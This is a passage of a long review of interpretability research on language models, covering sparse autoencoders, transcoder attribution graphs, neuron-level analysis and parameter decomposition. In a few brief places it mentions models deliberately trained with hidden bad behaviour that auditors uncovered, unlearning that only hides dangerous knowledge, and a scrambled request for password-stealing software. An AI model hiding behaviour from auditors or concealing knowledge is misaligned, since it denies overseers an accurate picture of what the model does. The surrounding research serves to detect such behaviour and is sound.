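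These results are only limited evidence against SAEs, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. A vector that starts at right angles to a real feature can still turn enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When the researchers fixed the decoder vectors completely, the share of variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions clearly helped. But fixed random directions still matched ordinary SAEs on a test of how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

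### Concepts that need more than one direction

The faults so far concern which directions an SAE finds, but some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite an example from GPT-2 in which the activations for weekday names formed a circle when researchers rebuilt them from one group of SAE features. Engels and colleagues cite similar circular patterns in Mistral and Llama models.

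If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, each is about 51 degrees from the next. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first number, so the model needs both numbers to tell them apart. It can move from any day to the next by rotating the point by the same 51 degrees.

An SAE could still represent the week with seven features, one for each day. The reconstruction might be perfect, but the seven labels would not show that the days form a cycle or that the model could count forward by rotation. Researchers would have to work this out from the angles between the features.

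A continuous quantity such as the time of day is harder to divide into features. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time. Its error is largest halfway between two directions, at 38% of the activation's length. Sixteen directions would reduce this to 20%, and a larger dictionary would continue to split them. Another SAE could use slightly different angles and do just as well. Splitting and instability would then occur even with perfect training, because no set of directions on the circle is the right one.

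Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that some features are surfaces with several dimensions rather than single directions. Nobody knows how much of a large model has this kind of structure.

### Practical tests and the case for discovery

If dictionaries captured a model's concepts well, their features should help with practical tasks, where the obvious alternative is a probe trained on labelled examples. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on identifying words' first letters, no SAE's features matched the probes. The features of very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those of less sparse SAEs caught more words but made more false identifications. SAEs also did worse than probes at detecting concepts in AxBench.

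Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Probes that used SAE features did better on some datasets, but they did not consistently improve on ordinary methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that simple probes were better than SAE features at recognising harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training data, and then gave SAE research lower priority. Gao and colleagues had reported more encouraging results on 61 classification tasks, but they compared SAE features with individual coordinates of the residual stream, which are a much weaker baseline than a trained probe.

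Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests all start from a concept researchers have already chosen, whereas a dictionary can find something nobody had in mind, as it did with Sonnet's internal-conflict feature.

Templeton and colleagues found another example when they studied Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. They calculated which features contributed most to the word "cannot". The top feature also responded to text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This suggests that the model was drawing on a general idea of harm rather than one specific to illegal drugs. Researchers could then test this hypothesis with labelled examples of other harmful requests.

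An incomplete dictionary can still be valuable for this purpose, because one feature can lead to a correct hypothesis even if the SAE missed thousands of others, and different runs may reveal different features. But finding nothing suspicious in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model contains nothing suspicious. Discoveries also need confirmation by other means, because SAEs easily produce plausible features from random networks.

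### Which faults better training could fix

Some of the faults look like engineering problems. Researchers have already reduced shrinkage and dead features. Larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts, although the compute they need rises quickly. Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries more stable by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAEs accounted for almost as much variance as ordinary ones. Researchers could make comparisons with random networks a routine part of testing.

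Absorption and combined features are harder to remove because they result from the sparsity penalty working as intended. In the example of colours and shapes, the dictionary with nine combinations scores better than the one with six basic features even if training finds the best possible solution, so more data or computation won't help. Researchers would need an objective that rewards something other than using few features, and Chanin and colleagues suggest methods that allow for hierarchies of concepts. The problem lies in how SAEs choose features, since the network in the example can still be described correctly with three colours and three shapes.

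Circles are a more direct problem for the idea of a correct list, because a complete description of the weekday circle would have to include the plane it lies in and how the model moves around it, and no list of separate directions provides these. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether models have a unique, complete and indivisible set of features, and they recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose also regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations.

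## Tracing how features combine to produce an answer

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, researchers would have to find out how the features affect each other. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method for tracing these effects on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

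### Replacing the MLP layers

SAEs are awkward for tracing how features combine because each describes activations at only one point in the model. Between one such point and the next, information passes through an MLP layer, whose nonlinear neurons can make one feature's effect depend on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer's neurons with its own features. It is a sparse network much like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct the activation it receives.

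In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the third MLP layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the activations of the features in layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions that those features write to layer 3.

Cross-layer transcoders give simpler results because each feature can write to several layers, and models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But with ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the model itself does this, the simpler account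 leaves it out.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On an average token, about 235 of its features are active. A 10-million-feature transcoder that the team trained for an 18-layer research model has an error of 11.5%.

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors build up over the layers, and a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor guide to any particular answer.

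The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back as constants. They also hold constant the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. By construction, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

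### Attribution graphs

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active. What reaches the threshold is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) measures how well the directions it writes match the target's encoder vector, after any movement through the fixed attention heads.

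Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature. A feature for the word "state" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2, and the reconstruction errors contribute −0.1. The Texas feature receives 2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.5. If its threshold is 1, its activation is 2.5, most of which comes from the Dallas feature.

An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the least important ones. It ignores the signs of the contributions and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, it multiplies these shares along each path and adds the results. If Dallas provides 80% of the input to Texas, and Texas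 provides 50% of the input to "Austin", that path gives Dallas an influence of 0.4. The algorithm keeps the nodes with about 80% of the total influence, and then the strongest connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. On a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the team treated the three features as one.

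The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers clamp a group of the model's features, usually to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. If the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always lower B, because the same vectors define both the connection and the intervention. Effects further along the chain are therefore more informative, especially changes in the word the model produces.

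### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" fed into others that promote naming a capital, whichever state it belongs to. The two paths met at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

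Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "Austin" features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

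The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The later layers must be able to take a state from these features and find its capital, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. This experiment is more convincing than amplifying a bridge feature to make a model talk about a bridge, because the researchers changed one step and correctly predicted the result of the next. But the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Some swaps with places other than US states also needed larger changes to the features, which raises the earlier worry about activations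 that never occur naturally.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, because it writes one word at a time.

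When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering at other tokens had no effect on the final word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, so they influenced both the rhyme and the wording that led to it. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

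This is good evidence that the model can choose a word several words ahead. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, so it is less clear how often this happens. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model did. When the method works, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting further tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens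 of words, while the written reasoning of newer models runs to thousands of words.

Reconstruction errors are one reason tracing fails. They appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs or labels. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The 18-layer model gave a more typical result when it completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Features and tokens accounted for 80% of the important inputs to nodes, but only 61% on a stricter measure that counts complete paths from the prompt to the answer.

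A transcoder could also match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. Suppose a layer doubles whole numbers, and the training text contains only numbers up to 100. A transcoder could learn a table of 100 answers and make no errors on that text, but a graph built from it would show memorisation even though the model does arithmetic.

To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' values for how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way. The effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but became much less similar over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

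Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes explains an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown name "Michael Batkin" revealed this. A graph for Jordan alone would not have included the suppressed features.

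Fixing the attention patterns made some graphs almost useless. One prompt mentioned Aunt Sally and ended with the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model had attended to that word. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph led to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model determined that option B, 1945, was right.

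### Explaining where the model attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and a higher score means that it takes more information from there. In the simplest version, the score depends on the residual stream at the current position, x, the residual stream at the earlier position, y, and a matrix W that belongs to the head:

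score = x · Wy

If SAEs describe x and y as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs. A feature with activation f and direction d at the current position, paired with one with activation g and direction k at the earlier position, contributes

f × g × (d · Wk)

Each score also includes terms for offsets and reconstruction errors. If 200 features were active at each position, a single score would have 40,000 feature pairs, so the researchers look at the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph to decide which scores are worth explaining.

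In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found attention heads that marked "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

In the multiple-choice question, attention heads attended to the option where features for a correct answer were active. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option could change the model's choice. The researchers could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

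The method also showed that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted, and others did so if it clashed. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Unexpectedly, the model did not seem to answer the banana question by recalling the colour of bananas and then comparing it with the colour in the question.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To limit each connection to a single attention step, Kamath and colleagues replaced the cross-layer transcoders with SAEs at every layer. As a result, contributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the graph may be even more specific to its prompt. Positions also compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically identify why some positions received little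 of it.

The attention layers can be replaced too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces them with thousands of simpler heads, few of them active at once. OpenMOSS, the group that developed Lorsa, later combined it with transcoders. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that makes such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Their example graph is for the Dallas question, now with attention nodes and a list of the feature pairs behind each one.

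Researchers can also retrain the model to attend to fewer positions. On ten graphs in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

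In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They proposed another way to split attention scores into interpretable parts.

### Open-source tools

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Few outsiders would train one just to study a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open models and a website where anyone can explore them. By August 2025, users of the site could also test a graph by steering its features (Lin, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*,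 2025).

Researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. The AI company Goodfire confirmed that cross-layer transcoders can reveal interesting structure with limited human guidance. But Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found hints that different kinds of sparse model may break the same mechanism into different parts. If so, some steps in a graph may reflect the choice of transcoder, much as the features in a dictionary depend partly on how researchers trained it.

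### From one prompt to every context

The Dallas graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles one sentence. It shows that the model can find a capital in two steps, but not that it does so for every city or phrasing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call their cases "existence proofs".

Small changes to a prompt can bring in different features. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the three graphs were largely similar. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning. The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so no single feature could represent "say 'during'" in general.

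To describe a mechanism in all contexts, researchers need connections that don't depend on the prompt. A transcoder provides some of these. The fixed weight from feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the directions that s writes in the layers before t. But because millions of features share one residual stream, almost every pair has some weight, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

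Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together made the list much more sensible. But this hides inhibition, since a feature that always silences another will never be active at the same time as it. The fixed weights also leave out every route through attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for examining individual attention heads.

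The method came closest to a general explanation with addition, where the team could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total on one path and works out the last digit on another. The second path uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

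The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the sum of 1959 and 36. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This result is much better evidence of a reusable mechanism than a graph of one prompt, although the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

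Even for addition, researchers mislabelled features when they relied only on the text that activated them. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a 6 and a 9. They could correct the label by checking the feature on every sum in the range they studied. A feature related to refusing harmful requests can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of inputs.

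## Reading neurons and weights directly, and training models to be readable

The features in an attribution graph belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the model, so an odd result may come from that network rather than the model. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying the model's own neurons or weights. Others train new models with so few connections that a person can follow them.

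### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, wrote a long essay against superposition in October 2026. He argues that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without untangling them first.

*Zoom In* concluded that neuron 4e:55 was not detecting anything cats and cars have in common. Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. The other example was the car signal that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network had stored the signal there, later neurons should recover it from that combination. Cammarata says none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

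He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then also comes to detect related things, and can go on to detect things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

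If superposition were the reason a neuron combines several concepts, the combination would reveal almost nothing about how those concepts are related in the network. Recursive generalization, by contrast, leaves a chain of steps that researchers can follow.

A person who looks for a link between two concepts can nearly always find one. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence of a real link, because new concepts have to branch off from earlier ones in a sensible order. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and reports that they expanded to cover neighbouring concepts. It would also help to mix real pairs of concepts with random ones and ask raters who don't know which is which how closely related each pair seems.

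Cammarata's other evidence from vision concerns the network's design. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He added later architectural improvements, which others had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the size and training data the same. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific cars. If lack of space forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, the effect should have been clearest in the small versions.

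*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this is consistent with the idea that early designs made neurons messy. It also means that training a network successfully is not enough to make its neurons readable.

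### An estimate of 90%

Neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. For an input x, the activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that stays nearly closed unless x points along g. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed direction, so the sign of a determines whether it pushes the stream along w or against it. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately because they can serve different functions.

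In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. An earlier project he started at OpenAI, which generated descriptions of neurons automatically, worked for under 2% of the neurons in GPT-2.

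The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater could count as three subjects. Cammarata says the exact number isn't very important, and that he kept a figure in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

In the same coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts's criticism was fair for the language-model figures, which rested on preliminary audits when the essay came out. Goodfire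 published a more systematic study three weeks later.

### Three tests on one language model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this kind of model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. But a small rise in loss can match the effect of a large cut in training computation. If ten times the computation lowered the loss by 10%, a 2.9% rise would be like training with about half the computation.

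They next asked how many jobs each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons had caused it to activate and how later parts of the model used its output. They then grouped the cases with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

This is a better approach than reading the text that activates a neuron, because the model can process two passages in the same way even when they look unrelated to a person. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had few enough modes to describe.

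Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, which they checked in three ways:

| Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict its activation token by token where it is strongly active | Undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone |
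| Write text that activates it | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The third result is impressive, because a writer with a vague or mistaken idea of what a neuron detects would have trouble beating 10 billion tokens. The first is easier to achieve than it looks. Random text is seldom about Colorado, so even a rough description will distinguish it from text that is. Most neurons are also strongly active on only a small share of text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the model that reads the description is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 1,000 passages, it will flag about 51, and probably only one of those will be correct.

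All these results also depend on the text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations and suggests several kinds of text to try next: gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, system prompts, strings of tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes, as a standard, that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell researchers more than they would learn by reading the prompt.

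### Larger models use more neurons per token

The finding that 92.2% of activations hardly matter came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same idea to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was far higher. The same thing happened in the other families, though the increase varied a great deal:

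| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more selective, which should make each one easier to label. But the rising number means that explaining what the whole model did on a single token requires accounting for more neurons.

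inneratom-ai also looked again at the model Goodfire had tested. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues had left it alone. Once the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all of these neurons together is more efficient, and 12% are then enough.

Neurons in experts may also look selective because of the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond mostly to legal text even if they wouldn't be selective otherwise. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result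 may not hold for that model.

Their study measures how many neurons a model needs, not how easy those neurons are to interpret, so it doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure. The group has said it will test that next.

### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one of two posts on this question from Anthropic's Fellows Program, focused on what each neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output direction with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

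One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was active both when the prompt concerned the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerned the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on the text that activated the neuron didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This would make neurons in different layers easier to compare than many researchers had assumed.

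They confirmed one of the old objections to reading neurons, which is that facts are spread over many of them. Researchers usually had to change a large number of neurons before a model got a fact wrong. For example, if ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "Paris", and "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 2, switching off any three doesn't change the answer, and another city wins only after five are off. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

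In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers chose neurons for a task from their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their outputs, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods, which SAE features had failed to do in AxBench.

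Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) keeps the same set of neurons, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap did this with models deliberately trained to behave badly, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

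### Why readable neurons are not a readable network

Suppose Cammarata's estimate is right and every neuron in a large model has an accurate label. Researchers would have a better list of the model's parts than any SAE has provided, without reconstruction error. They would still need to know how the parts work together.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. The 14,000 neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 98 million pairs, while the 286,000 in the largest form about 41 billion. Most of these pairs have no important connection, and a particular behaviour may depend on very few of them. Researchers found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the answer on one standard test of subject-verb agreement. But finding the neurons that control one behaviour is far easier than accounting for all of a model's behaviours,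 including those nobody has thought to test.

Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers. Attention determines which earlier words can affect a neuron, and a list of neurons doesn't show how it does this. Cammarata acknowledges that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves, so it covers attention as well as neurons. It is used to find which parts of the weights the model needs for a given input, unlike SAEs and transcoders, which are used to find directions in the activations.

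The most advanced version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an input x, the first subcomponent measures how far x points along v₁ and writes that amount of u₁. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle overlapping features. Subcomponents from different matrices can be combined into larger components, although Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed to.

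Training looks for a decomposition with four properties:

- The parts add up to the model's original weights. An extra term for each matrix makes up any difference.
- As few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- The model gives the same output whichever of the unimportant parts researchers remove, in any combination and to any degree.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The first and third requirements are mainly what keep the explanation true to how the network computes its outputs. A transcoder could imitate a layer that doubles numbers by memorising 100 separate answers, as in the earlier example, but parameter decomposition can't. If the layer's only weight is 2, a separate part for each of the 100 inputs would need a weight of 2 to give the right answer alone, and the parts would add up to 200. If each had a weight of 0.02 instead, the total would be correct, but every input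 would need all 100 parts. The only good solution is a single part that doubles its input. For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method to avoid splitting one mechanism into many.

Checking every combination of removals is impossible, so the methods differ in which ones they try. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the predecessor of VPD, chose them at random, which can miss serious problems. Suppose that on some input 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change a score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel out. If researchers weaken each part by a random amount, the score typically moves by about 0.3. If they remove only the 50 that push downwards, it rises by 5. VPD searches during training for the removals that do the most damage, so it would reveal that these parts matter.

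Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Goodfire counts about 10,000 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less splitting, and VPD better balanced using few parts with reproducing the model's output.

The attention results are the most novel, because SAEs and transcoders have struggled with attention. Many of the subcomponents had a recognisable function that was spread over several heads. For instance, one in the first part of an attention score responded to certain linking verbs, such as "is", and together with another on the earlier word, it detected "it" followed by a linking verb. Studying one head at a time would show only part of this.

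As a further test, the researchers used what they had learned to rewrite by hand a part of the model that predicts emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. This is close to the test that Olah and colleagues proposed for circuits. It is a single edit in a small model, but such edits are difficult with transcoders because their features don't correspond to particular weights.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but nobody has yet shown this. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more than 500 times as many parameters as the model decomposed in the paper, and a trillion-parameter model has about 15,000 times as many. The method also assumes that a network has separable mechanisms and uses only some of them at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, outside toy networks, one first has to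 accept that such mechanisms exist.

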